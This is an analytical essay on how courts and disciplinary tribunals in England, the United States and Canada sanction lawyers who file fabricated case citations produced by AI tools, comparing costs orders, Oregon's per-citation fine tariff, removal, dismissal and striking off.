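A wasted costs order addresses only part of this list. It repays the parties' expenses but not the court's, and the amount does not directly depend on how the fabricated material got into the case.

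The lawyers' counsel argued that the ordeal of public criticism reduced the need for anything more. Sharp accepted that such criticism is painful, but wrote that "save in exceptional circumstances" it is unlikely to be enough on its own.

Sharp then considered contempt, which requires knowing that the material was false or lacking an honest belief in it. Forey denied using AI. Sharp reasoned that either Forey had deliberately cited fake cases, or she had used AI and her signed denial was untrue. Either would be contempt, so the case crossed the threshold for bringing proceedings. There was arguably a third possibility, because Forey suggested in a late statement that she might have relied on AI summaries in Google's search results without realising what they were. Her counsel did not directly argue that the fake cases had come from there, and nobody produced evidence of it. That was enough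 to set the explanation aside at this stage, when the court asks only whether someone may have committed contempt. The explanation could have mattered a great deal at a trial, where the judge would have to be sure.

The court nevertheless decided not to proceed, for five reasons. Summary proceedings were a poor way to settle the disputed facts. The court could not use them to examine the people who had trained and supervised Forey. She had already faced public criticism and a regulatory investigation. She was very junior, apparently out of her depth, and in difficult circumstances at home and at work. Finally, the court was mainly concerned that lawyers should understand the consequences of unchecked AI research. Sharp added that the decision was "not a precedent" and referred both Forey and the law centre's solicitor to their regulators.

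The case heard alongside it shows that costs depend only loosely on the number of fake cases. The solicitor Abid Hussain had relied on his client's AI research in a claim for £89.4 million, and a judicial assistant's list exposed 18 non-existent cases. Hussain also faced a referral. When Sharp gave judgment, Forey and the law centre already owed £4,000 over five fake cases, but no court had ordered Hussain to pay anything because the trial judge had postponed the question of costs.

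### The American routes

US federal courts have three main ways of making a lawyer pay the other side's fees.

| Power | Conduct required | What the lawyer can be made to pay |
|---|---|---|
| Rule 11 | Filing a paper without a reasonable inquiry | Reasonable fees directly resulting from the breach, if the opponent asked for sanctions and deterrence requires it |
| Section 1927 of Title 28 of the US Code | Multiplying proceedings "unreasonably and vexatiously" | The excess costs and fees that this conduct caused |
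| Inherent power | Bad faith | Fees that the opponent would not have paid without the misconduct |

An opponent who spends hours finding a fake case cannot recover fees for that work under Rule 11 if the lawyer withdraws the case within the rule's 21-day period, because the withdrawal defeats the opponent's motion. If the judge raises the matter first, Rule 11 allows a penalty payable to the court but no fees for the opponent. Section 1927 applies more readily to a lawyer who spends months refusing to withdraw the case than to the original error, because a single bad citation in a brief hardly multiplies the proceedings, as the refusal does. An English applicant avoids these difficulties because negligence and provable waste are enough, if the judge considers an order just.

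The limit on inherent power comes from the US Supreme Court's decision in *Goodyear Tire & Rubber Company v. Leroy Haeger, et al* (2017), which did not involve AI. The Haeger family sued Goodyear after their motorhome swerved off the road and overturned. Goodyear repeatedly withheld tests showing that the tyre ran unusually hot at highway speeds, and the family learned of them only after settling. A trial judge ordered Goodyear to pay all $2.7 million that the Haegers had spent on the case since Goodyear's first dishonest response, reasoning that the misconduct was so serious that there was no need to show which costs it had caused.

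The Supreme Court reversed the award. Justice Elena Kagan wrote that a court using ordinary civil procedure may only compensate the victim, so it can award only the fees the victim would not have paid "but for" the misconduct. The Haegers had spent about $700,000 on claims against other defendants and on proving their medical losses, and would have spent it even if Goodyear had behaved honestly. To punish Goodyear as well, the judge would have had to provide the safeguards of a criminal case, such as proof beyond reasonable doubt. Kagan allowed judges to estimate, aiming at "rough justice" rather than perfect accounting, and to award every fee in the rare case where the misconduct caused them all.

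Suppose a lawyer spends twelve hours answering a motion that cites eight real cases and two fake ones. If she spent nine of those hours on the real arguments, she can recover only the other three, plus the time spent seeking sanctions. If the motion rested entirely on the two fake cases, she could reasonably claim all twelve, since an honest lawyer might never have filed it.

### $55,597 in Alabama

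The Volokh Conspiracy's *$55K Sanctions Related in Part to AI-Hallucination-Filled Court Filings* (2026) reproduces much of one of the best-documented awards. Franklin Eaton represented plaintiffs suing the owners' association of a motorcoach resort. In July 2025 he filed a response containing invented cases, false quotations and misstatements of law. The defence asked for sanctions, and the federal judge, Terry Moorer, twice ordered Eaton to explain himself. Eaton filed many responses but did not correct all the errors. He arrived unprepared at the first hearing and then repeatedly asked for postponements. In March 2026 Moorer found that he had acted in bad faith.

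The defence claimed 218.9 hours of work by six people and gave the date, task and hourly rate for each entry. Three of the six did about 90% of the work. The average rate was $254 an hour, and Moorer noted that every rate was below what he had recently approved elsewhere. (The published extract gives one lawyer's rate as $359, but the total comes to exactly $55,597 only if that rate was $350.) He accepted every hour, partly because the court had spent a similar amount of time, without reimbursement, checking citations, drafting orders and reading Eaton's replies.

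The award covered only the misstatements of law. Moorer had other complaints, including that Eaton took about twelve days at trial to present what he had estimated would take two. Moorer did not charge Eaton for any of that, which is consistent with *Goodyear*. He addressed the wider pattern with a published reprimand, an order to file the ruling in Eaton's other cases, and a recommendation that the Alabama bar find Eaton incompetent to practise.

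Fox News' *Federal judge fines, reprimands lawyer who used AI to draft court filings* describes another of Moorer's cases. James Johnson, an Alabama lawyer in a drug case, had also filed invented citations. In almost the same words, Moorer found that both men's misconduct was "more than mere recklessness". He fined Johnson $5,000, about one-eleventh of what Eaton had to pay. Eaton's resistance made his conduct worse, but Moorer took the $55,597 figure from the defence's time records, not from an assessment of how much worse it was.

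### *Zhang v. Chen*

Courts in British Columbia award ordinary costs to compensate a party for some of what it spent. They award special costs, which are higher, to punish and to express condemnation.

Chong Ke, a Vancouver lawyer, represented a divorced father who wanted to take his children to China. According to Fasken's *Cautionary tales of using AI chatbots* (2024), her application relied solely on two cases that ChatGPT had invented. The mother's lawyers could not find the cases and asked for copies. Ke admitted by email that the cases were fake and apologised, and the application went ahead without them.

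The mother's lawyers asked for special costs against Ke personally, and Justice David Masuhara refused. Law360 Canada's *Generative AI still no substitute for professional expertise, B.C. judge says* (2024) reports that he called such an order an "extraordinary step", which requires reprehensible conduct or an abuse of process. He did not think Ke had meant to deceive anyone, and negligence was not enough. But Proctor's *B.C. lawyer reprimanded for citing fake cases invented by ChatGPT* (2024) reports that he still made her pay for the time her opponents had spent finding out that the cases were fake. He also ordered her to review all her files.

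Masuhara did not order Ke to pay special costs, even though he wrote that citing fake cases "is an abuse of process", in a passage quoted by CTV News' *B.C. lawyer who submitted ChatGPT hallucinations to the court*. This is probably because the appeal decision he followed requires a serious abuse or deliberate dishonesty or malice, according to LexBlog's summary. On that reading, an abuse caused by carelessness does not justify special costs.

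According to Global News, Masuhara also counted in Ke's favour that the mother's lawyers were well resourced and that there was "no chance" of the fake citations slipping through. Those facts affect how much harm Ke risked, but she deserves no credit for them. The same two citations might have influenced where the children went if the other parent had had no lawyer.

### What a costs order measures

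A costs order is based on the opponent's expense, which can vary enormously for the same fault. Suppose a lawyer recklessly cites one invented case. The table estimates the opponent's expense in different scenarios, using the average rate in Eaton's case.

| What happens next | Opponent's time | Cost at $254 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody notices | None | $0 |
| The judge's assistant finds it and the lawyer withdraws it | None | $0 |
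| The opponent looks it up and the lawyer withdraws it at once | 10 minutes | $42 |
| The opponent searches for an afternoon, writes a letter and gets an admission | 4 hours | $1,016 |
| The lawyer denies the problem and the opponent has to apply for costs | 20 hours | $5,080 |
| The dispute lasts as long as Eaton's | 218.9 hours | $55,597 |

The last figure is more than 1,300 times the $42, although the lawyer was equally reckless when she filed the motion. The bill also depends on which firm the opponent hired. At $1,000 an hour, the afternoon would cost $4,000. In practice, the opponent probably wouldn't ask for the $42, because asking would cost more than that.

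The differences are partly within the lawyer's control, because an honest answer to the first letter stops most of the spending. If Forey and the law centre had admitted on 4 February that the cases were fake, the council would have had little reason to apply for costs, and most of the £4,000 would never have arisen. Candid lawyers therefore tend to pay less, but two equally evasive lawyers can still receive very different bills if one faces a thorough and expensive opponent.

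Costs also don't take account of what the lawyer can afford. A £2,000 order may be a heavier burden for a trainee barrister or a charity than $55,000 is for a large firm. UIC Law Library's *Flood of AI-Related Sanctions Persist* (2026) describes a Chicago case in which a big firm and one of its lawyers had to pay $59,500 for a brief with 14 misrepresentations of law. That is $4,250 for each one, compared with £800 for each of the five fakes in *Ayinde*. Neither court set its figure by counting fakes, so these amounts don't measure degrees of fault.

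Defenders of costs orders reply that the orders are meant to compensate the opponent, not to measure blame. A careless driver who hits a new sports car owes more than one who hits an old van, and few people find that unjust, because the payment repairs the damage. If courts reduced the bill for a lawyer who was merely negligent, the innocent opponent would bear the rest. *Ridehalgh* takes much the same view, treating wasted costs as distinct from discipline. An order does not require the finding of serious personal misconduct that a disciplinary penalty would.

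That reply justifies full compensation whatever the lawyer's state of mind. But the amount then doesn't measure fault, and it causes problems when a court treats it as if it did. English law leaves some room to do so, because *Ridehalgh* describes the power as "compensatory and not merely punitive", and Ritchie's £5,000 reduction shows what can result. *Goodyear* leaves no such room for an American judge using inherent power. A judge who wants to punish as well as compensate needs a separate order under a power that allows punishment.

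The Sixth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Ohio, Michigan, Kentucky and Tennessee, treated reimbursement and punishment separately in *Whiting v. City of Athens* (2026). According to UIC Law Library, it ordered two lawyers to reimburse more than $30,000 of their opponents' fees and also imposed punitive sanctions of $15,000 on each. In a bankruptcy case described in Bloomberg Government's *Bankruptcy Judge Reprimands Ex-Gordon Rees Lawyer for AI Citations*, the law firm Gordon Rees reimbursed more than $55,000 of its opponents' fees days before the sanctions hearing. The judge still reprimanded the lawyer responsible and ordered her to give the ruling to the clients, opposing lawyers and judges in all her active cases.

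## How do courts set fines, and can there be a price list?

A judge who wants to punish a lawyer, and not merely repay the opponent, usually imposes a fine. The money goes to the court, so the amount does not have to match anyone's legal bill. In federal court, Rule 11 limits the fine to "what suffices to deter repetition of the conduct" by that lawyer or others in a similar position.

Those two aims can call for very different amounts. A lawyer whose mistake made the national news may need no fine to be careful next time, while lawyers who have got away with it may need to see a large one. Neither aim determines a specific amount, so many judges look at what others have imposed. In *Gardner v. Combs* (2025), a federal court reviewed earlier cases and found fines of $1,000 to $6,000. Following earlier cases keeps fines consistent but also repeats any mistake the first judges made about how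 much was enough.

### The Oregon tariff

In December 2025 the Oregon Court of Appeals set a tariff, meaning a fixed penalty per item. In *Ringo v. Colquhoun Design Studio, LLC*, Chief Judge Lagesen (2025) set the penalty at $500 for each false citation and $1,000 for each made-up quotation or legal proposition. The studio's lawyer owed $2,000 for filing a brief that cited two non-existent cases and attributed a false statement of law to a real one.

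Lagesen called the situation "exceptionally grave". The lawyer had breached professional duties, judges had lost time they could have spent on other cases, and false precedents undermine a system that relies on earlier decisions to treat like cases alike. These reasons don't explain why the figure should be $500, and for that she relied on penalties from other courts, which in her examples ranged from $1,000 in Illinois to $10,000 in California. She found her rates reasonable for what appeared to be a lawyer's first offence, and did not say what the penalty for a second would be.

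She did not explain why a false quotation should carry twice the fine for a false case, but the difference makes sense because errors about real cases take longer to catch.

### $15,500 in *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*

Nine days after *Ringo*, Mark Clarke, a federal magistrate judge in Oregon, applied the tariff to a much worse case. Joanne Couvrette had sued her two brothers for control of the family winery, seeking $12 million. NWSidebar's *Parade of Horribles* describes three briefs, filed over five months, that contained 15 fake cases and eight fabricated quotations. The fine on her lead lawyer, Stephen Brigandi, was simple to work out:

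- 15 citations at $500 each: $7,500
- 8 quotations at $1,000 each: $8,000
- Total: $15,500

Clarke also struck out the briefs, dismissed Couvrette's claims permanently, sent his decision to the Oregon State Bar and awarded the defendants their legal fees. *Fake Citations Lead To $15,500 Sanction, $94,700 In Costs And Fees* (Mealey's, 2026) puts the fees and costs at $94,704.38. Tim Murphy, a local lawyer who had joined the case because Brigandi had no Oregon licence, had to pay 15% of that amount. The fine set by the tariff made up only 14% of the $110,204.38 total.

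Clarke called the case "a notorious outlier in both degree and volume", according to ABA Journal's *Federal judge hands down $110K penalty against 2 lawyers for AI errors*. The tariff accounted only for the volume. When the defendants pointed out the fakes, Brigandi removed them and refiled his argument, which Clarke described as an attempted cover-up. The tariff would have produced the same $15,500 if he had confessed at once.

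### Departures from the tariff

Oregon's own judges have been less strict with the formula. In *Doiban v. Oregon Liquor & Cannabis Commission*, a lawyer's brief contained at least 15 fake cases and nine fabricated quotations, for which the tariff gives $16,500. The Court of Appeals capped the fine at $10,000. The Volokh Conspiracy's *$10K Fine for Lawyer Who Filed Brief Apparently Containing Many Hallucinations* (2026) reproduces the court's reasons: the lawyer had answered its questions before *Ringo* came out, explained in detail how the fakes got into the brief, and introduced new checks at his office. He had also described serious health problems, but the court did not list them among its reasons for the cap.

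The cap was generous, given that the opponent had emailed him about the fakes in April 2025 and he did nothing for seven months, until the judges questioned him in person. It also meant that some errors added nothing to his fine, because the judges had noticed inaccurate descriptions of real cases but saw no point in counting them once they had decided on a cap.

A month later, Lagesen (2026) herself chose a different remedy in *Williams v. Honl*. A brief in that case cited nine cases, six of them with invented quotations or for propositions they could not plausibly support. Under the tariff, the fine would have been at least $6,000. Lagesen instead ordered the lawyers to pay the opponent's fees of $8,044.25 and added no fine. She considered the award significant in itself, and the responsible lawyer's explanation had persuaded her that it would not happen again. That lawyer had at first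 tried to substitute a rewritten brief without mentioning AI.

People without lawyers have paid a flat $500 in two Oregon cases. Keith Powell, who was claiming unemployment benefit, cited several fake cases and quotations. He learned of similar errors in his other lawsuits months before the hearing but did not warn the court. Joyce (2026), in *Powell v. Employment Dept*, fined him $500 without counting the fakes. In the Oregon Supreme Court's *Witkin v. McGreevy* (2026), the man who filed the fakes agreed that $500 was appropriate, and the court accepted that amount. The Oregon Court of Appeals' *Notice Regarding Court Imposition of Sanctions for Submission of Fabricated Authority* warns of fines, fee awards and dismissal but lists no amounts.

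### Fines without a formula

Elsewhere, judges explain their fines in ways that are hard to compare. In *Noland v. Land of the Free* (2025), a California appeal court fined a lawyer $10,000, an amount it called "conservative", because the fabrications had made it spend too much time on a straightforward appeal. That reasoning comes close to charging the lawyer for the court's costs.

The Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, put more weight on candour. Judge Elrod's opinion in *Fletcher v. Experian Information Solutions, Incorporated* concerned a reply brief with 21 errors, according to *5th Circuit Sanctions Lawyer $2,500 After Finding AI Errors* (Mealey's, 2026). The lawyer, Heather Hersh, first denied using AI, then said she had used it only to tidy her prose, Legal Newsline reports. The court fined her $2,500 and said it would probably have imposed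 less if she had accepted responsibility.

The next month, the Sixth Circuit imposed a punitive sanction of $15,000 on each of the two lawyers in *Whiting*. That was six times what Hersh paid, although she had been evasive too.

The tariff would have changed several of these outcomes:

| Case | Fabrications | Oregon tariff | Actual fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Mata* | 6 non-existent opinions | $3,000, before counting quotations | $5,000 |
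| *Ringo* | 2 citations, 1 statement of law | $2,000 | $2,000 |
| *Couvrette* | 15 citations, 8 quotations | $15,500 | $15,500 |
| *Doiban* | At least 15 citations and 9 quotations | At least $16,500 | $10,000 |
| *Powell* | Several citations, multiple quotations | At least $3,000 | $500 |
| *Williams* | 6 misused cases | At least $6,000 | None, but $8,044.25 in fees |
| *Fletcher* | 21 errors | $10,500 to $21,000, depending on their kind | $2,500 |

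### Is the number of fakes a good measure?

The tariff's main advantage is that a lawyer can work out the likely fine in advance. It also treats lawyers with the same errors alike, whichever judge they get, and reduces argument. Every adjustment for remorse or bad timing, like the one in *Doiban*, makes the fine less predictable.

But the number of fakes is a poor guide to fault. Suppose a lawyer asks a chatbot for supporting cases, gets ten, and files them all without checking. She owes $5,000 if all ten are fake but only $500 if one is. She skipped ten checks in both cases, and the size of her fine depends on which model she used and how obscure her topic was. A lawyer who deliberately invents one precedent on the point that decides the case would also owe $500.

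The total also depends on what the court counts as an item. In *Doiban*, some of the nine quotations were attributed to cases that did not exist, and the court charged for the quotation as well as the case. One invented case with one invented quotation therefore brings a fine of $1,500, though a single search would have revealed both errors.

The tariff also does not distinguish one bad decision from several. Brigandi filed three bad briefs over five months, and the lawyer in *Doiban* filed one. Before the cap, the fine for the single brief was $1,000 higher than the fine for the three, because it had one more false quotation. Charging for each filing would have come closer to counting how many times a lawyer chose not to check.

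More fakes cause more harm, since each one takes time to investigate. A lawyer who rereads her brief also has more chances to notice a fake when there are ten than when there is one. Both points support a larger fine for more fakes, though not one that rises in exact proportion. Once a judge has found fabrications behind six of nine cases, as in *Williams*, the lawyer has to rewrite the brief anyway, so a seventh would make little difference.

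A fixed price also ignores what people can afford. At $254 an hour, the average rate in Eaton's case, a lawyer brings in $500 in about two hours. Powell paid the same amount while seeking unemployment benefit. This is unfair, and it is also a legal problem for a federal court, because the sum that suffices to deter one person may be trivial or excessive for another.

### *Johnson v. Dunn*

In *Johnson v. Dunn* (2025), a ruling from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Alabama four months before *Ringo*, Judge Manasco decided that a fine was the wrong penalty for Matthew Reeves and two colleagues. Under the Oregon tariff, Reeves's five ChatGPT citations would have meant a $2,500 fine if each counted as a false citation.

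Manasco reviewed earlier AI cases, in which most fines were between $500 and $5,000. If fines and embarrassment worked, she wrote, "there would not be so many cases to cite". She publicly reprimanded all three lawyers, removed them from the case and referred them to their licensing authorities. She also gave them ten days to send her order to every lawyer in their firm, and to the clients, opposing lawyers and judges in all their pending cases. Reeves and his colleagues had filed motions about the exchange of evidence before trial, which Rule 11 does not cover, so she relied on the court's inherent power.

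The number of cases is weak evidence that fines don't deter, since nobody knows how many there would have been without them. Manasco's stronger argument is that a modest fine has little effect if the client learns of the misconduct and keeps the lawyer. Removal takes the work away from the lawyer, so it is a harsher penalty when the case is worth more. It also burdens the client, who has to find a new lawyer. Manasco saw no hardship here because Alabama's attorney general had other lawyers ready, and she paused the case for 30 days, but a client with less money could lose far more.

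The firm, Butler Snow, asked for leniency because real cases supported the same legal points. Manasco called that "a stroke of pure luck" and refused. Leniency, she reasoned, would encourage lawyers who already feel sure of the law to skip checking their citations. She was right, because a lawyer who has not looked for a real authority deserves no credit when one turns up.

She also refused to count the bad publicity, saying that courts should not leave professional discipline to the press. Other judges have a good case for disagreeing, because if a sanction should go no further than deterrence requires, a judge has reason to consider how much deterrence has already taken place. Castel took publicity into account in *Mata*. In *Fivehouse v. U.S. Department of Defense* (2026), a former federal prosecutor who had attributed words to real cases that do not contain them received only a public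 reprimand, because of the professional consequences he had already suffered.

### The case for proportionality

In *Reasonable or Overreach?* (2025), Ralph Artigliere, a retired judge, and William Hamilton, a law professor, think Manasco went too far. They stress that the motions were routine and stated the law correctly, and that the opponent suffered little beyond the work of exposing the errors. Only Reeves knew that ChatGPT was involved, yet his colleagues received the same sanctions. The firm then had 2,400 citations in 330 filings reviewed, and the review found no other fabrications.

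They contrast this with *Lacey v. State Farm*, decided two months earlier. Michael Wilner, a retired judge overseeing part of that case, had questioned two citations in a document from two large firms. The lawyers corrected those two but left other false ones. Wilner refused the order the lawyers wanted and made the firms pay about $31,000 in fees and costs, but he did not penalise or name the individual lawyers.

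To make such decisions more consistent, Artigliere and Hamilton propose that judges give a score of low, medium or high, with reasons, on four "pillars":

- Harm: whether the fakes prejudiced a party, wasted the court's time or spread into other documents.
- Culpability: what each lawyer knew, what their role required, and what warnings they had received.
- Remediation and candour: how quickly and fully they corrected the error, and whether they looked for others and repaid the opponent.
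- Deterrence: whether this was a single lapse or a pattern, whether a narrower remedy would work, and what a sanction would do to the lawyer's other clients.

The combined scores point to a level of response:

| Overall score | Response |
|---|---|
| Low to medium | Corrected filing, payment of fees, written warning, compulsory training |
| Medium to high | Public reprimand, notice to the parties, limits on filings in the case |
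| High | Removal from the case, suspension from that court, referral |
| Several high scores with aggravating factors | Wider suspension, or referral with immediate restrictions |

The levels work only if a high score for candour means that the lawyer showed very little of it. Brigandi would then score high on almost everything, and Clarke's severity looks right. Reeves would score high on culpability but low on candour and repetition, which suggests a reprimand without removal. His two colleagues would probably receive a lighter penalty, which is the framework's clearest improvement on Manasco's order.

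However, the framework would not settle the main disagreement. Artigliere and Hamilton rate the harm in *Johnson* as small because the fakes misled nobody. Lagesen thinks that any false precedent threatens the rule of law, so she might rate the harm as high every time. Two judges could then reach different levels on the same facts, although they would at least have to say where they differed. The levels also include no fines, so a judge who wants to impose one still needs another way to choose the amount.

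Artigliere and Hamilton add that the known cases are few compared with the millions of documents that US lawyers file each year. This point is less persuasive, because the known cases are only those that somebody caught.

### Dismissal

Dismissing a case is the harshest response for the client, who may have done nothing wrong. Couvrette lost a claim for $12 million, over a hundred times what her lawyers had to pay in total. A client can sue the lawyer, but would normally have to show the original claim had a good chance of succeeding.

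US courts treat dismissal as a last resort. *Maturin v. T-Mobile* (2025) lists five factors a judge should ordinarily consider before dismissing a case: the harm to the other side, the interference with the court's work, the culpability of the litigant rather than the lawyer, whether the court gave a warning, and whether a milder sanction would be enough. In *Williams*, Lagesen refused to dismiss the appeal because nothing suggested that the client had encouraged the use of fabricated material.

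Clarke dismissed Couvrette's case partly because she may have produced the fakes herself. The defendants said she had probably used AI to draft the briefs, and neither she nor Brigandi answered the allegation. Clarke wrote that their silence "speaks volumes". Couvrette told a newspaper she planned to appeal.

Repetition can also lead to dismissal. In *O'Shea v. Novak* (2025), a federal court in Florida dismissed a case after the plaintiff's lawyer admitted using AI without checking the results in eight related cases. Buckley (2026), in *Oregon Supreme Court dismisses petition because of false AI-generated legal citations*, describes plaintiffs who filed a declaration citing at least four more non-existent cases less than 12 hours after receiving an order about their fake citations. The court dismissed their petition. In *Witkin*, decided the same week, the man who had filed the fakes went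 through each one and admitted using AI. The court struck out his document but let him file a corrected version at his own expense.

### Compulsory training

Some judges order training, usually alongside a fine. In *In re Martin* (2025), the court ordered a bankruptcy lawyer who had filed fabricated authorities to pay $5,500 and attend a national course on AI with a senior partner. Training suits people who did not understand the risk, such as the man in *Witkin*, who said he had not known that AI could invent cases. It would have taught Reeves little, because his firm had already warned its lawyers about inaccurate AI output. He also admitted that he knew of the firm's restrictions on using AI and had not followed them.

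Lagesen's condition for letting lawyers replace a fabricated brief addresses that kind of fault more directly. In both *Ringo* and *Williams*, a lawyer who wanted to submit a new brief had to certify that they had drafted it without generative AI, read every source and confirmed that each one existed. Reading the sources takes time that the lawyer can hardly charge to the client, which burdens a lawyer with high fees more than a flat $500 would.

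## What have disciplinary tribunals punished, the error or the cover-up?

A judge can make a lawyer pay for a fabricated citation, but usually only a disciplinary body or a state's highest court can take away the lawyer's licence. In the few cases decided so far, lawyers who filed unchecked AI text once and then admitted it have kept practising, with a reprimand or some restrictions, while those who lied about it have had their licences suspended. The heaviest sanction went to a lawyer whom nobody accused of lying, but who filed unchecked AI text again after a warning.

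### How a tribunal arrives at a sanction

In England and Wales, the Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA) investigates solicitors and can rebuke or fine them itself. It takes the most serious cases to the Solicitors Disciplinary Tribunal, which can also suspend solicitors or strike them off the register.

The tribunal first decides whether misconduct probably took place. It then judges how serious the misconduct was, based on the lawyer's culpability, the harm, and any aggravating or mitigating factors. Finally, it considers the available sanctions, starting with the lightest. US tribunals that follow the American Bar Association's Standards weigh similar factors.

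Harm includes damage to public confidence in the profession, so the tribunal can rate harm as high even when no client lost anything. Because the sanction is mainly meant to protect that confidence, the professional's illness or money trouble counts for less than it would in a criminal court.

### Not every breach is misconduct

A tribunal can punish conduct only if it is serious enough. The Court of Appeal explained that threshold in April 2026, in a case about money laundering checks. The law firm Dentons had acted for the chairman of a foreign bank without properly establishing where his wealth came from. The tribunal found that Dentons had broken the money laundering regulations, but dismissed the disciplinary charges because it did not consider the breach "serious, culpable and reprehensible". A High Court judge overturned that decision because, in her view, any breach of the regulations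 automatically broke the SRA's rule that firms must comply with their legal obligations.

Bean, Baker and Zacaroli (2026), in *Dentons UK and Middle East LLP v Solicitors Regulation Authority Ltd*, rejected her reading. They asked the SRA's barrister whether a firm would be guilty of breaking the rule if its office lacked the right firefighting equipment, and he said it would. The judges thought this would expand discipline far beyond its traditional scope. A finding of misconduct carries a stigma, and "mere negligence" had never been enough to justify that finding. Their test is whether competent and reputable solicitors would consider the conduct serious enough to be professional misconduct. They also dropped the tribunal's three-adjective formula and sent the case back for a new panel to apply the test.

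A solicitor who files a fake case could therefore be negligent enough to pay wasted costs without being guilty of misconduct. Sharp said in *Ayinde* that such a lawyer should expect a referral, but a referral only starts an investigation. Most solicitors would probably regard filing a brief full of unchecked AI research as serious, but they might well excuse a colleague who checked every citation and missed one that AI editing inserted afterwards. The tribunal will probably have to distinguish between such cases soon, because the SRA received 42 reports of possible AI misuse in the year to July 2026, according to ComplexDiscovery's *A lawyer fed AI citations to his own regulator* (2026).

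### *SRA v Kumar*

The tribunal's first AI case was more extreme than either of these examples. In January 2024 a criminal court convicted Abhishek Kumar, an immigration specialist on the SRA's register of foreign lawyers, of knowingly employing a man who had no right to work in the UK. Kumar had handled the man's immigration applications and knew his status in detail. He received a community order with 150 hours of unpaid work, and in January 2026 the SRA brought disciplinary proceedings over the conviction. Kumar represented himself and filed a written defence on 12 March.

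He had drafted it with AI. The Solicitors Disciplinary Tribunal's *Solicitors Regulation Authority Ltd v Abhishek Kumar* (2026) lists four cases that he misused, all of them real:

- *Chan*, to which he gave the wrong year and reference.
- *James*, for which his reference led to an unrelated dispute about intellectual property.
- *Day*, which he cited on whether sanctions are proportionate, although the court in that case had not considered sanctions.
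- *Baxendale-Walker*, which he cited for the SRA's duty to act fairly, although it concerned who should pay the costs of disciplinary proceedings.

The SRA's barrister noticed the errors on 8 April. The SRA told Kumar about them, drew his attention to *Ayinde* and asked for copies of the cases. He replied by email the next day, admitting that he had used AI, apologising and offering corrections. He had used AI to write this email as well. It gave another wrong reference for *James*, with quotations that the SRA could not find in the judgment, and quoted the word "prosecutor" from *Baxendale-Walker*, where it does not appear. When the SRA wrote again on 13 April, Kumar admitted the same day that AI had drafted the email. He said he lacked the expertise to verify AI output.

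The SRA did not allege dishonesty. Kumar accepted that he had been reckless but blamed exhaustion and ill health, and he denied lacking integrity. He also argued that *Ayinde* did not apply to him because he was not a solicitor. The tribunal rejected that argument and found that he had misled it and failed to act with integrity. It called his culpability "very high" because he repeated the conduct after the SRA had explained his errors to him, and it gave the repetition "very substantial weight".

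The tribunal also rated the harm as high. The SRA's own barrister had suggested that Kumar should get some credit for acting for himself and not for a client. The tribunal accepted that this reduced the actual harm, but refused to treat it as mitigation because Kumar himself stood to gain from the false material. It struck him off, and said it would have done so for either the conviction or the AI filings alone.

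Another panel might not strike a lawyer off for the AI filings alone. This panel had just found that Kumar had exploited a vulnerable client, and it referred to his criminal conviction when describing the damage to the profession's reputation. It also asked whether "exceptional circumstances" justified anything less than striking off, citing *James* and another decision about dishonest solicitors, who are normally struck off. It did not explain why the same approach should apply to Kumar, whom nobody had accused of dishonesty. The panel said it did not want to restrict what other panels could decide on different facts.

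One of its criticisms of Kumar seems unfair. It saw a lack of insight in his claim that he had "mistakenly believed" AI to be a "lawful drafting aid", but AI is a lawful drafting aid. Kumar's fault was not checking what it produced.

The tribunal held that typing mistakes in citations were not serious enough to be misconduct. Its own judgment gives two different references for *James*. It also suggested that citing a non-existent case might be worse than giving an incorrect citation, "as occurred here". The Legal Futures headline, *Lawyer struck off for using fake AI-generated cases before SDT*, makes the facts sound worse than they were, though the tribunal's own summary also mentions non-existent cases. Striking off is the tribunal's heaviest sanction, so it could not punish inventing a case more severely, even if that is worse.

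Kumar did not try to hide his use of AI. He admitted it the day after the SRA first asked, and again on the day of its second letter. The tribunal punished him for failing to check its output, most heavily for the occasion when he could no longer claim he did not know he had to.

### Other lawyers who did it again

The Florida Supreme Court suspended Thomas Neusom for two years in a case that included invented citations, but the length of the suspension is a poor guide to the penalty for fake citations alone. *AI Hallucinations, Sanctions, and Context* (Artigliere, 2026) reviews the findings behind the court's brief order. Neusom left fabricated citations uncorrected after his opponent identified them. He also ignored court orders, reargued points he had already lost, and filed for bankruptcy in bad faith to avoid an eviction. A federal court had sanctioned him before, and he did not attend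 his own disciplinary hearing. Artigliere concludes that the fake citations supported a finding of unfitness that the other conduct had already established.

A Georgia prosecutor, Deborah Leslie, repeatedly filed documents with wrong or fictitious citations in a murder case. ABA Journal's *Prosecutor suspended by state supreme court for artificial intelligence use* reports that the Georgia Supreme Court barred her from appearing before it for six months. The ban covers only that court, so it is much narrower than a six-month loss of licence, although a murder defendant has far more to lose than most opposing parties.

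### Lawyers who lied

Mary Hyun-Sook Lee, known as Jisuh Lee, is a Toronto lawyer who practises alone. In 2025 she filed a written argument in a family case that linked to four precedents. Three did not exist, and the court in the fourth had reached the opposite result from the one she described. Thiele (2026), in *Lawyer receives 6-month suspension for misuse of artificial intelligence*, recounts what followed. At the hearing, the judge, Frederick Myers, asked her whether she had used ChatGPT to write the argument, and she said no. She then claimed she had learned from her staff that AI had drafted part of it, and later said a law student had prepared it, though she had not employed one since the previous summer. When her regulator, the Law Society of Ontario, asked for the names of the staff involved, she refused. She admitted that she had written the document herself only after the investigator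 reminded her that the law required her to answer.

In July 2026 Ontario's Law Society Tribunal suspended her for six months and ordered her to pay CA$10,000 in costs. It said her mistake was failing to verify the AI's output, and that using AI was not misconduct in itself. According to Law Times' *‘Out of character’*, the tribunal was "concerned" by her "reckless reliance" on the fake cases but "extremely troubled" by her lies. It gave her credit for a clean record of 30 years, real remorse, and continuing to represent her client without pay after legal aid withdrew its funding.

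Lee and the Law Society jointly proposed the six months, so the tribunal approved a negotiated figure. "Reckless" is also questionable. Lee said she had not known that AI invents cases until Myers confronted her, and the tribunal accepted that she had little or no experience with the technology. If she did not know, her original error was negligence.

Zachariah Crabill's case in Colorado followed a similar course three years earlier. In April 2023 a client hired him to prepare a kind of motion he had never drafted. He cited cases from ChatGPT without reading them, according to the Colorado Office of the Presiding Disciplinary Judge's *People v. Zachariah C. Crabill* (2023). He discovered before the hearing that some were wrong or fictitious, but he neither told the court nor withdrew the motion. When the judge raised doubts, Crabill blamed a legal intern. Law Week Colorado's *Court Opinions*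 reports that he admitted the truth in an affidavit six days after the hearing.

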